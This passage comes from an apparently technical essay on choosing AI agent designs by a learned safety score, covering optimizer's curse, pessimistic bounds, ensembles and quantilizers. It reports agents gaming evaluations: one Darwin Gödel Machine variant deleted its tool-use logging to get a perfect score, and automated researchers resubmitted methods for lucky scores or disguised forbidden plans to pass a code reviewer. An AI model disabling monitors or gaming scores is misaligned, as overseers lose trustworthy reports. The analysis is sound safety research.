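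Laboratory tests provide a firmer check. *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (Pacesa, Nickel and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for designing proteins that attach to a chosen target. It follows the gradients of AlphaFold2, a network that predicts protein structures, and then filters the results with further checks. Depending on the target, between 10 and 100 per cent of the designs tested worked. This shows that a search can optimize directly against a learned predictor and still find designs that work.

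But even a 10 per cent success rate is useful in biology, where researchers can test a few dozen proteins and discard the failures. Developers building only one agent need the first design to work. They also face success rates that vary more than the predictor's scores would suggest. Every protein tested in the laboratory had passed the same kind of computer screening, yet for some targets most failed.

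### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

In 2025, Zhang, Hu and colleagues described the Darwin Gödel Machine, which searches over AI agents. A coding agent proposes changes to its own program, and the system tests the new version on programming tasks and keeps it in an archive that later versions can build on. Over 80 rounds, the share of real software faults that the agent fixed on the SWE-bench benchmark rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The language model inside the agent stayed the same, so the gain came from better tools and working methods.

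In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to stop the agents from claiming to have used tools they had not used. Their scoring function checked the log for special markers showing whether a tool had run. Against instructions, one variant removed the code that logged the markers and got a perfect score because the function then had nothing to detect.

This is a small, real case similar to the earlier example, in which a design disables monitoring and then ranks first for safety. The scoring function was a simple program, and a learned predictor might have detected the trick. But the search was short, and nobody was trying to defeat the check. The researchers found the problem by reading the variant's changed code. Finding it would be harder if an agent's dangerous features lay in its trained network.

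### Searching for methods that make models safer

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) comes closest to studying a search for safety itself. AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a method, spent about 30 minutes training the model with it and received a score.

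The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each one, it measured the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The researchers then took the geometric mean across benchmarks, so a method that made no progress on one of them scored zero overall. This stopped the agents from doing well by exploiting a single benchmark, which seems to have mattered because methods they optimized on only one benchmark did not generalize.

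For each fault, the researchers kept one further benchmark secret from the agents. They used it to choose among the leading methods, so the winner's result on it could also be too high. They therefore ran a final test that played no part in the choice. It used Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI system invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and a judge scores the conversation. If the errors in a final test are independent of those that influenced the choice, the winner's result on it is free of the optimizer's curse, however many methods the agents tried.

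The gains largely held up on tests other than the scores being optimized. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults. Under Petri, the selected methods did better than the untrained model on almost every fault and conversation length, and the improvement carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also report that Petri results improved as the optimized scores rose. The searches covered roughly 150 methods per fault and showed no sign of a point where higher scores began to bring worse Petri results.

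The winning scores were still too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this when they compare the agents with 28 human researchers, whose ideas the best methods beat. They note that the agents' figure is the highest of about 150 noisy results, whereas the humans submitted one-shot ideas that they could not refine. A rough calculation shows how large the error could be. Suppose all 150 methods were equally good and each model passed half of the 200 examples on each of four benchmarks. The average of the four results would have a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, and the best of 150 would look about 4.7 points better than it was. The real figure is probably smaller, because every method faced the same examples and so shared some of the luck.

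### What the checks let through

To preserve general abilities, the evaluator also rejected a method if the trained model scored clearly below the untrained one on mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. Each test had only 200 to 300 questions, so a drop usually had to exceed 11 to 13 points to trigger a rejection.

Instruction-following fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. None of these drops was large enough to trigger a rejection. The pattern is hard to attribute to chance, because if rises and falls were equally likely and independent, all ten would fall only about once in a thousand times. Safety training may reduce instruction-following even without a search. But a search that rewards safety and ignores any loss below a threshold gives the agents no reason to avoid such losses. A safety predictor that failed to detect losses of that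 size would have the same effect.

Chen and colleagues also found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of the 39, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model" in its reasoning. Other agents copied a benchmark's format into their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the program that reviewed their code. Only the repeat submissions ever worked, and only one of them reached the top three on its leaderboard.

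An agent that resubmits the same method is searching only through noise, as is someone who rewords one design's description 100 times and keeps the best score. Chen and colleagues caught the resubmissions because they kept a full record of each agent's work. They caution that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that more determined ones might tamper with the scoring.

### When the gains fail to carry over

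The researchers also tried the method on a stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. The best of more than 50 attempts scored 65 per cent on a Petri audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The agent was optimizing the Petri score in this experiment, so the 65 per cent is itself a selected figure. The main experiment had used Petri to check such figures.

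Tokenfeed's *Claude crushed an alignment benchmark then flopped in the real world* describes an earlier Anthropic project in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 searched for ways to let a weak AI model teach a stronger one, a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. In five days, and for $18,000, they reached a nearly perfect score and beat a human team. Although that score had implied a large gain, Anthropic found no statistically significant improvement when it applied the winning method to a production model. The method may still have helped slightly, since a test can miss a small gain.

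Differences between the two projects may explain the results. Chen and colleagues used several benchmarks for each fault and chose the final method using a benchmark the agents had never seen. Their larger models were also still open research models, with the same faults as the small ones. Neither project gives developers a rule for predicting when a winner's advantage will carry over to a new setting.

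In both searches, the agents trained a model with every method they proposed and then tested how it behaved. Their scores therefore measured actual behavior, with errors from small samples and imperfect benchmarks. A search through agent designs would lack these measurements, because a safety predictor would have to estimate an agent's behavior from a description of it.

Some faults may appear only when an agent works for days, which would make each test slow and expensive. Chen and colleagues propose training a forecaster to predict which methods will work, so that researchers can focus their experiments on the most promising ones. The reliability of such a search would depend on how well the forecaster can judge untested safety ideas.

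### Judging safety research from a description

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well AI models predict which of two proposals for AI safety research an expert preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers considered each proposal, first alone and then in pairs, discussing their disagreements before they revised their scores. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other human experts.

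Even the experts agreed with one another on only 53 per cent of comparisons before discussion, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68 per cent when Baig and colleagues kept only judgements made after discussion and with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then dropped pairs whose scores differed by less than two points, which left 92 pairs with a fairly clear winner. The differences that matter among top-ranked designs would often be smaller than those in the remaining pairs.

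Selection may partly explain the 60 per cent. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models on 92 pairs, and guessing on that many pairs gives a standard error of about 5 percentage points. If all 19 models had guessed independently, the best would have scored almost 60 per cent on average. However, there is some evidence of real skill. Fable 5's result rose from 48 to 60 per cent when it had more computing power for reasoning, and rose by the same amount when it scored one proposal at a time. The other 18 models all scored within two standard deviations of chance.

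According to the LessWrong summary of *TASTE*, Fable 5's accuracy was 69 per cent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60 per cent come from the same set-up, the model agreed with the experts on only about four of the other 18 pairs, whose proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues think models give too much weight to how directly a proposal answers the question, even when instructed not to. Eighteen pairs are too few to be sure. But developers searching for a safe design would be comparing many answers to one question, and their search would exploit a systematic error such as a preference for designs that match the wording of the request.

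Readers of the LessWrong post objected to the comparison with humans. The experts could discuss their judgements and the models could not, and one of the researchers conceded that it would be fairer to say the models did worse than pairs of experts after a discussion. Another reader estimated that the experts had spent about ten minutes on each proposal and thought neither side had had enough time to form a considered opinion. A more serious limitation is that the benchmark measures agreement with experts, and nobody knows which proposals would have led to good research.

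Suppose, nevertheless, that a predictor ranked agent designs with this accuracy. If scores and true safety are both normally distributed with correlation ρ, the chance that they put two random designs in the same order is

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

The predictor in the main example has a correlation of 0.71, which corresponds to an accuracy of 75 per cent, close to the estimate for human experts. An accuracy of 60 per cent corresponds to a correlation of 0.31. Developers who searched through 1,000 designs would then choose one with an expected true safety of 1.0 instead of 2.29. If true safety keeps its standard deviation of 1, the winner's raw score would average 10.5, more than ten times its expected true safety. Developers would still do better than if they picked at random, but they would learn almost nothing from the score about whether the design was safe enough to build.

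### Judgement with and without experiments

Models do far better when they can test their ideas. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments, had a separate coding agent run them, and used the results to decide what to try next. The study measured how much computing power each model needed to match the best attempt by a human expert on each problem. The experts used 2.3 times as much computing power as the strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

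The two benchmarks use different tasks and models, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it fits the difference between the settings. Researchers who run experiments find out which ideas were overrated and can drop them, which they can't do by only reading proposals. Similarly, a search that relies on a predictor's estimates until it builds the winner can't find out which designs were overrated before choosing one, and better experimental skill would not change that.

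*TASTE* and the experiments on training methods also differ in what happens after a mistake. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that research by AI agents could fail even if no agent sabotages it. Much alignment research consists of loosely defined tasks that people find hard to check, so the results could look convincing and still contain systematic errors that neither humans nor agents notice. The developers would then wrongly believe that they had succeeded.

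## Do pessimistic safety estimates solve the problem?

Developers could allow for the predictor's errors by using a pessimistic bound, a safety estimate low enough that a design's true safety should rarely fall below it. In the main example, errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, so only 5 per cent of them exceed 1.64. If developers subtract 1.64 from a design's score, the design's true safety will be at or above the result 95 per cent of the time.

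A common mistake is to calculate such a bound for every design and then rely on the winner's. Of the 1,000 designs in the search, about 50 are less safe than their bounds. The search is more likely to pick these because they are the designs the predictor overrates most, and the winner's bound is too high about 80 per cent of the time. Subtracting the same amount from every score also doesn't change which design wins.

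### A bound for the whole search

A simultaneous bound holds for all candidates with a stated probability. If developers accept a 5 per cent chance that at least one of their N bounds is too high, they can allow each bound a 0.05/N chance of being too high. The chance that at least one fails is at most the sum of the separate chances, 0.05, even if the errors are related. For 1,000 designs, each bound may fail only once in 20,000 times, so the margin rises from 1.64 to 3.89 standard deviations.

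If every bound holds, the winner's bound holds too, however the developers picked the winner. Selection therefore cannot invalidate a simultaneous bound as long as the bound's assumptions are true. The next table applies the correction to the main example.

| Designs scored (N) | Margin | Average top score | Average bound on the winner | Average true safety of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 0 | −1.64 | 0 |
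| 10 | 2.58 | 2.18 | −0.40 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.29 | 3.55 | 0.26 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.89 | 4.58 | 0.69 | 2.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.33 | 6.88 | 1.55 | 3.44 |

A longer search raises both the guaranteed safety and the true safety, but the guarantee is weak. On the log-odds scale used earlier, a bound of 0.69 means at most a 5.3 per cent chance of serious harm, while the winning design's actual chance is about 1.1 per cent. Developers who wanted a guaranteed risk below 0.2 per cent would need a design with a score of 7.9, which only about one in 90 million reaches.

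Pessimism can also improve the choice itself if the predictor is less certain about some designs than others. In the earlier example, the familiar design has a raw score of 2 and an error standard deviation of 0.5, while the novel one has a raw score of 4 and an error standard deviation of 2. Subtracting a margin of 1.645 standard deviations gives lower bounds of 1.18 and 0.71, so the familiar design ranks higher.

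The correction assumes that developers know how the errors are distributed. If the density of large errors falls as 1/x⁴, the chance of an error above x falls as 1/x³. Making that chance 1,000 times smaller then requires a margin 10 times as large, compared with 2.4 times as large if the errors are normally distributed.

The correction also assumes that the scores do not influence which designs developers try next. In the earlier example with 1,000 irrelevant details, developers scored only 1,001 versions of a design and reached an error of +10. The error of a random version had a standard deviation of 0.32, so a correction for 1,001 designs would have subtracted only about 1.2. A valid correction has to cover all 2^1000 versions that the search could have reached, so it would subtract about 37 standard deviations, or 11.8. That covers the error of 10 but would make almost any real design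 look dangerous.

### The most worrying plausible theory

"Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?" (Bengio et al., 2024) obtains a simultaneous bound in a different way. Its analogy is a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. If the committee always adopts the highest estimate of harm from any member, the true probability of harm cannot be higher than that estimate. A vote could go wrong because the member with the correct theory might be in the minority.

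Some theories are more plausible than others, so the method keeps only those with enough posterior weight. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then takes the highest probability of harm under any theory it kept.

In the earlier example, three theories with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 put a design's chance of causing harm at 1, 5 and 40 per cent, and the ordinary Bayesian average was 5.7 per cent. If α is 0.5, only the leading theory remains and the pessimistic estimate is 1 per cent. Lowering α to 0.2 raises the estimate to 5 per cent, and lowering it to 0.05 raises it to 40 per cent.

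The guarantee depends on how far the data can mislead the predictor about the true theory. Bengio and colleagues show that the inverse of the weight the predictor gives the true theory does not rise on average as data arrive. A quantity that is never negative and does not rise on average has at most a probability δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the weight of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior probability.

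Two bounds follow from this. With probability at least 1 − δ, Proposition 4.3 gives, at all times and in all contexts:

P(harm | true theory) ≤ maximum over all theories i of [posterior(i) × P(harm | theory i)] / [δ × prior(true theory)]

Proposition 4.5 adds the condition that α < δ × prior(true theory). With probability at least 1 − δ, it then gives, again at all times and in all contexts:

P(harm | true theory) ≤ maximum over the kept theories i of P(harm | theory i)

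The condition on α ensures that the true theory is kept, so the maximum estimate among the kept theories is at least as high as the true theory's.

Suppose the true theory has a prior probability of one in 1,000 and developers accept a 1 per cent chance of failure. The divisor in Proposition 4.3 is then 0.00001. If the leading theory has a weight of 0.7 and puts the chance of harm at 1 per cent, the bound is at least 700, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. Proposition 4.5 avoids this division and always gives a probability, which is why Bengio and colleagues consider it much stronger. But it requires α to be below 0.00001, which developers cannot check because they do not know which theory is true or what prior it has. If the true theory takes 100 bits to describe, its prior could be around 10^−30, and α would have to be even smaller.

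The words "in all contexts" matter most for a search. Bengio and colleagues are concerned with the actions an agent might take, but their argument would also cover questions about agent designs. The bound fails only if the data have pushed the true theory out of the kept set, and the questions developers ask don't affect that. Developers could score a million designs, revise them in response to the scores and build the one with the lowest bound, and the chance of failure for the whole search would still be at most δ. The margin therefore would not have to grow with N.

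This would also have changed the earlier choice between designs A and B. The Bayesian average favoured B despite a small chance that a hidden hazard made it certain to cause serious harm. With α at 0.00001, the hazard theory stays in the set, so B's bound is 100 per cent and developers would choose A.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these ideas on a simulated bandit, a slot machine with ten arms that paid out differently. Each arm had ten features that were either on or off, and a hidden pattern determined which features paid. The pattern could take 1,024 forms, each a theory with the same prior probability. The agent favoured arms it expected to pay well, but the bandit exploded and ended the game if a single payout exceeded a threshold. The most attractive arms were therefore also the most dangerous, as when a company's profits conflict with safety.

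Each game lasted up to 25 steps, and the researchers ran 10,000 games for each setting. A guardrail blocked any arm whose estimated chance of causing an explosion was above a limit, and the game ended if it blocked every arm. They compared four ways of making the estimate:

- Proposition 4.5, with different values of α
- Proposition 3.3, a related result for independent data, which uses the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and predicted harm
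- the ordinary Bayesian average over all theories
- the true theory, which a real guardrail would not know

With α close to 1, the guardrail from Proposition 4.5 rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. The agent's reward rose with α up to a point, but with a limit of 10 per cent per step, it eventually fell because so many games ended early. With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every arm, so there were few explosions and little reward. At intermediate values, the guardrail did about as well as the Bayesian average, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse on both measures. The guardrail from Proposition 3.3 was about as cautious as the one with a low α, even though the game broke its assumption of independent data.

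Knowing the true theory did not prevent explosions when the limit was loose. An agent that takes a 10 per cent risk at each of 25 steps has a 93 per cent chance of causing at least one explosion, so the limit has to be strict even when the estimate of each step's risk is perfect.

In this game, Proposition 4.5 guarantees that the bound will hold with a probability of at least 1 − 1,024α. That figure is negative once α exceeds about 0.001, so the guarantee is then meaningless. A 95 per cent guarantee needs α below about 0.00005, which is near the end of the range where the guardrail blocks nearly everything. At larger values of α, the bound held much more often than guaranteed, but mainly because of the less dangerous actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 50 per cent, a large α usually led to an underestimate. Developers who checked only how often a bound held across all designs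 could likewise miss that it was too low for the dangerous ones, which would let those designs compete with safe ones.

The game was also easier than a search for agent designs. The true theory was always on the list, and with only 1,024 theories the computer could calculate every weight exactly.

### Taking the lowest of several estimates

With a large neural network, researchers can rarely list the plausible theories, so they often train several models and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment using groups of five reward models. They tried combining the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty that grew with the disagreement.

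The researchers searched through up to 12,500 answers and saw no decline in quality with either of the cautious rules. Depending on the rule, final quality was up to about 30 per cent higher than with a single reward model, and up to about 75 per cent higher when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. But with those wrong labels, the plain average eventually led to worse answers. When they used reinforcement learning instead of best-of-N, the cautious rules reduced the decline but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

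These are good results, but the lowest of five estimates is not a simultaneous bound. If the models' errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, all five estimates will be too high for one design in 32, or about 31 in 1,000. Fifteen such models would keep the chance of any failure among 1,000 designs below 5 per cent. But Coste and colleagues trained their five models from the same starting network on the same data, varying only the order of the data and the random starting values of the final layer, so the errors were unlikely to be independent.

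In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and size, from five separately pretrained networks. The models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data but disagreed about the answers that a search selected, especially if they came from different pretrained networks. On a summarization task, answers chosen by a single large reward model beat the original model's answers 85.3 per cent of the time. Averaging five models from the same pretrained network raised this to 87.3 per cent, and averaging five from different networks raised it to 90 per cent. Taking the lowest score generally worked less well than the other ways of combining scores.

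Some errors survived even with separately pretrained reward models. After reinforcement learning, about half of a chatbot's answers were lists, compared with about 8 per cent in the training data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and left out numbers when the reward was for factual accuracy. All the reward models gave these outputs high scores, so even the lowest score was high. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles often underestimate uncertainty far from their training data, because their members extrapolate in the same wrong way.

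*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves the corresponding result for averages. As the number of reward models grows, the outcome of optimizing against their average approaches the outcome of optimizing against the average of infinitely many such models. This is as good as using a perfect reward model if the infinite average is correct, but adding more models does not remove a bias they all share. Predictors trained on the same records of existing agents would probably share mistakes about new kinds of agent, the mistakes developers most need to detect.

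### Estimates trained to be low

A similar problem arises in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns from a fixed record of past actions and cannot try new ones. An action that the record barely covers may look excellent only because its estimated value is too high, so researchers often choose actions by a lower bound on their value.

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, applied this idea to physical and biological designs. While their model learns to predict how good a design is, the training procedure repeatedly searches for designs that the model currently rates highly. It then changes the model to lower its estimates for those designs and raise them for known ones. Training minimizes

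½ × (average squared error on known designs) + w × (average estimate for designs the search finds − average estimate for known designs)

where w sets the degree of caution. If w is too small, the model can still overrate new designs. If it is too large, the search never leaves the known ones.

On seven problems from Design-Bench, the conservative method achieved an average normalized score of 0.985. The average was 0.852 when the search used an ensemble's mean prediction, 0.829 when it used an ensemble's lowest prediction, and 0.750 when it used a single ordinary model. The conservative method was also the only one whose best design beat the best known design on every problem. However, each method proposed 128 designs, and its score came from the best of them after testing. That is a fair comparison for a laboratory that can test 128 proteins, but it does not show how good a single untested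 choice would be.

The accompanying theorem has a similar limitation. If w is large enough and several other conditions hold, the model's estimates for designs that the search finds are on average no higher than their true values, but individual estimates can still be far too high. The protection also covers only the region that the training search explored. A longer final search could leave that region and find designs that the model was not trained to underestimate, so Trabucco and colleagues use 50 search steps in both training and the final search.

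*From Curiosity to Caution* adds a penalty to an existing reward model. A small network learns to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. Its error is larger on unusual answers, and the method subtracts this error from the reward score. On school mathematics problems, choosing the highest-scoring of 512 answers gave 81.1 per cent accuracy with the penalty and 71.5 per cent without it.

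On harder reasoning problems of a kind the small network had not been trained on, accuracy was 11.0 per cent with the penalty and 1.7 per cent without it. Choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward score gave 22.1 per cent, because the reward model was so unreliable on these problems that any use of its score made the choice worse. A penalty for unfamiliarity also has an obvious drawback in agent design, which is that it favours designs like those people have already built. It also does nothing about a dangerous design that looks typical.

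Huang and colleagues make the choice itself more cautious. Best-of-N selection makes any type of candidate at most N times as likely to be chosen as a random draw would. So if the predictor's root-mean-square error on random candidates is ε, the winner's average error is at most √N × ε, whatever the shape of the distribution. This limit is weak for a long search, since with an error of one percentage point and 10,000 candidates it is 100 percentage points.

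Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, sets a cutoff and picks at random among the candidates that score above it, with probabilities proportional to how far their scores exceed the cutoff. A parameter controls how strongly this favours the highest scores. Huang and colleagues prove that the method's expected loss compared with a good choice stays below a fixed limit, however many candidates it draws.

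The cautious method was tested against choosing the highest-scoring of 8,192 answers, using one language model, three sets of problems and four reward models. It had the higher average in eight of the twelve comparisons. The clearest difference came with the weakest reward model on school mathematics, where the cautious method raised accuracy by 0.9 per cent over the original model and choosing the highest-scoring answer lowered it by 5.6 per cent. Many of the other differences were not statistically significant. The comparisons also used the best setting of the caution parameter, which researchers can find for mathematics because they know the right answers. Developers choosing an agent design would have to set the parameter without knowing which designs were safe.

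### A theory missing from the list

The bounds in the 2024 paper require the true theory to have a prior probability above zero. Otherwise, the predictor may never settle on one theory. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and a predictor that considers only two theories, that the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time and that it lands heads 30 per cent of the time. As the tosses continue, the predictor swings between near certainty in one theory and near certainty in the other.

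Chance alone can cause this. If 55 of the first 100 tosses are heads, the data favour the 70 per cent theory by about 4,800 to 1, and with α at 0.001 the predictor drops the other theory. A fair coin gives a split at least this uneven in more than a third of such runs. If tails stands for harm, the pessimistic bound on the chance of harm is now 30 per cent, although the true chance is 50 per cent.

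No theory that a computer can store is likely to describe the whole world correctly, so strictly speaking the true theory may always be missing. Bengio and colleagues suggest that future bounds might need only partial explanations, like the stories people tell about how a risky decision could go wrong. They have not yet proved such a bound.

### Caution that rejects every design

Keeping more theories makes it less likely that the true one is missing, but it also means more theories can rule out a design. With α at 0.00001, a theory can do so if it fits the data as well as the leading theory and takes no more than 16 extra bits to describe, about as much information as two letters of text. One such theory might be that any agent above a certain level of ability turns against people. If nobody has built an agent that capable, the data cannot refute the theory. Every design above that level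 then has a bound near 100 per cent, so the bounds no longer help developers choose among those designs.

If that theory is true, rejecting every design is the right decision, but developers would get the same answer if it were false. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could show the system examples of harmless behaviour. That could work for everyday actions, but the mentor would have no harmless examples of a new kind of agent.

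### Errors in the bound itself

Even if the true theory is on the list, a computer still has to find the most worrying theory for each design. Bengio's post on convergent safety bounds proposes training a network to search for plausible theories that predict harm. One way is to suppose that a given action has caused harm and ask which theories would explain it. If a thorough search finds no such theory, developers can be more confident that none exists. But the 2024 paper warns that approximating the set of kept theories is much harder than approximating the posterior.

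A pessimistic predictor takes the maximum harm over theories, so missing a theory in this search can only make its estimate too low. If it averaged over theories instead, missing one could make the estimate too high or too low. Choosing the design with the lowest predicted maximum therefore favours designs whose worst theory the network failed to find.

Suppose the network finds the worrying theory for 999 of every 1,000 dangerous designs. If a search includes 5,000 dangerous designs, about five will appear safe, and some may rank above the designs that are safe. To keep the chance of any such mistake below 5 per cent, the network could miss the theory for no more than about one dangerous design in 100,000. The guarantee that held for all designs at once, without a correction for N, applies to the exact maximum. When a network estimates that maximum, developers again need to correct for the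 size of the search.

Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper uses a conservative threshold to allow for estimation error, but this helps only if the error is smaller than the margin. The 2024 paper lists conservative correction for a learned predictor's dangerous errors as an open problem.

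## How much safer is it to search less, or not to search at all?

Pessimistic bounds lower the scores but still let developers pick the design with the highest one. Developers can instead leave the scores unchanged and select less strongly on them. At the extreme, they write one design, score it once and use the score only to decide whether to build it. With only one design, they can't pick the most overrated of several. But in the main example, a design drawn at random has an average true safety of 0 and about a 13 per cent chance of causing serious harm. Some selection would be worthwhile if there were a limit on what could go wrong.

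### Drawing from the top fraction

A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, which is the distribution candidates come from before any selection. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) devised the rule for AI agents choosing actions, where the base distribution might weight each action by how likely a person would be to take it. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the results.

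The rule limits the expected value of any cost that is never negative, and the proof takes a few lines. Let p(a) be the probability of design a under the base distribution. The quantilizer gives each design in the top fraction the probability p(a)/q and all others zero, apart from any tie at the boundary. No design's probability therefore exceeds p(a)/q. If c(a) is the cost of design a, then

expected cost = sum of Q(a) × c(a) ≤ sum of [p(a)/q] × c(a) = (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution

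where Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of choosing a. A quantilizer with q at 10 per cent can be at most 10 times as costly as a random draw, and one with q at 1 per cent at most 100 times. Developers don't have to know what the cost is. The predictor's errors can have any distribution and can depend on true safety in any way.

In the earlier example, one design in 10,000 is dangerous but gets a score of 10. Let the cost be 1 for those designs and 0 for the rest. With q at 1 per cent, the chance of choosing a dangerous design is at most 100 × 0.0001, or 1 per cent. It is also no lower than that, because all the dangerous designs score high enough to be in the top fraction. The other 99 per cent of the time, the chosen design has an average true safety of 1.89, so the expected true safety is

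0.99 × 1.89 + 0.01 × (−10) = 1.77

Nobody can rank an entire base distribution, so in practice developers would draw N designs and pick one at random from the top 1 per cent. The bound still holds, because each design comes from the base distribution and has at most a 1/(qN) chance of being picked.

| Designs scored (N) | Best-of-N: chance of a dangerous design | Best-of-N: expected true safety | Quantilizer, q = 1%: chance of a dangerous design | Quantilizer, q = 1%: expected true safety |
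|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.66 | 1.0% | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1.12 | 1.0% | 1.75 |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | −5.32 | 1.0% | 1.77 |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | −10.00 | 1.0% | 1.77 |

At 100 designs the two rules are identical, since the top 1 per cent is a single design. Beyond 100, best-of-N becomes more selective with every design scored, while the quantilizer's estimate of where the top 1 per cent begins only becomes more accurate.

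Developers who stopped at 100 designs and chose the best would get the same protection as with a quantilizer and lose little. In the main example, their choice would score 3.55 on average, compared with 3.77 for the quantilizer's. Taylor proved that the quantilizer has the highest expected score of any rule that makes no design more than 1/q times as likely to be chosen as a random draw would. It gives the highest-scoring designs as much probability as the limit allows, until the probabilities add up to 1.

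The choice of q matters more. When q is 10 per cent, expected true safety is 1.23. When q is 0.1 per cent, it is 1.16, because a tenth of the designs in the top fraction are dangerous. When q is 0.01 per cent, all of them are. The best value is a little above 0.5 per cent, but developers would need to know how common the dangerous designs were to work that out.

Developers can also follow the rule by drawing designs one at a time and building the first that passes a fixed threshold, which gives them a random member of the top fraction, just as a lottery would. The overvaluation that Marks described for thresholds therefore applies to the rule too.

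### The base distribution has to be safe already

The quantilizer's guarantee limits the chance of serious harm to 1/q times the chance for a random design from the base distribution. With q at 1 per cent, developers who want a limit of 0.2 per cent need a base distribution in which a random design has at most a 0.002 per cent chance of serious harm. In the example that chance is 13 per cent, so the limit is 1,300 per cent, which rules nothing out.

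The actual chance of serious harm falls to about 3 per cent. This improvement depends on the predictor being mostly right about ordinary designs. Their contribution to the risk drops from 13 per cent to about 2 per cent, while the contribution from dangerous designs rises from 0.01 per cent to 1 per cent.

Using a quantilizer to search for safety is awkward because, whenever its guarantee is good enough to rely on, a random draw from the same base distribution has a guarantee 1/q times better. Taylor's proposal avoids this problem because the score there measures something other than safety. In one of MIRI's examples, the score rewards curing cancer, and the base distribution makes it unlikely that the system will cut cancer deaths by making people die of something else first. Developers could likewise rank designs by usefulness and rely on the source of those designs for safety. But they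 would then need a source of safe designs, which the search was supposed to provide.

Human behaviour is a reasonable base distribution for everyday actions because people have tried most of them many times and seen the results. Human-written designs are the obvious candidate for a base distribution over agents, but nobody has a comparable record for highly capable agents. The designs people write today also rely on training methods that, in Bengio's account, give agents goals nobody chose.

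Humans have produced too few designs to fill a large sample, so developers would probably train a model to imitate human designers. If one in 1,000 of the model's designs had a flaw that the predictor rated as a strength, a quantilizer with q at 1 per cent would choose a flawed design 10 per cent of the time. If the model had aims of its own, it could put the flaw in any share of its designs.

A base distribution can also look safe only because rare benefits offset rare harms. Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) separates the part of an outcome that the score captures from the part it misses. If the missed part can only be a loss, quantilizers give the best possible guarantee, but if it can be an unlimited gain or an unlimited loss, only sampling directly from the base distribution gives any guarantee.

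For example, suppose that out of every 1,000 designs, one does hidden good worth 1,000 units, one does hidden harm worth 1,000, and the rest do neither. A design drawn at random then has an expected value of zero. But if the harmful designs score well and the beneficial ones don't, a quantilizer with q at 1 per cent picks a harmful design a tenth of the time and never picks a beneficial one, for an expected loss of 100 units.

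Carey also explains why penalizing unusual designs can't replace the random draw. If developers always build the design with the best penalized score, that design gets all the probability, and its hidden loss can be arbitrarily large.

### When safe designs are rare

The inequality also limits how often a quantilizer chooses a safe design. If one design in 100,000 is safe, a quantilizer with q at 1 per cent will choose a safe one at most 0.1 per cent of the time, even with a perfect predictor. To make a safe choice likely, developers would have to make q much smaller, which would also raise the limit on how often the quantilizer could choose a dangerous design.

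Whether any value of q works depends on how common the two kinds are. Let s be the share of designs that are safe and d the share that are dangerous but outrank them, and assume the predictor ranks everything else correctly. The best choice is q = s + d, which takes in all of both groups, and the chance of getting a safe design is then

s / (s + d)

If one design in 1,000 is safe and one in 10,000 is deceptive, the chance of picking a safe design is 91 per cent. If the two figures are swapped, the chance is 9 per cent, and no other q raises it. A quantilizer can therefore help only if designs that fool the predictor are much rarer than safe designs. Nobody knows whether that is true of advanced agents.

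### Choices that multiply

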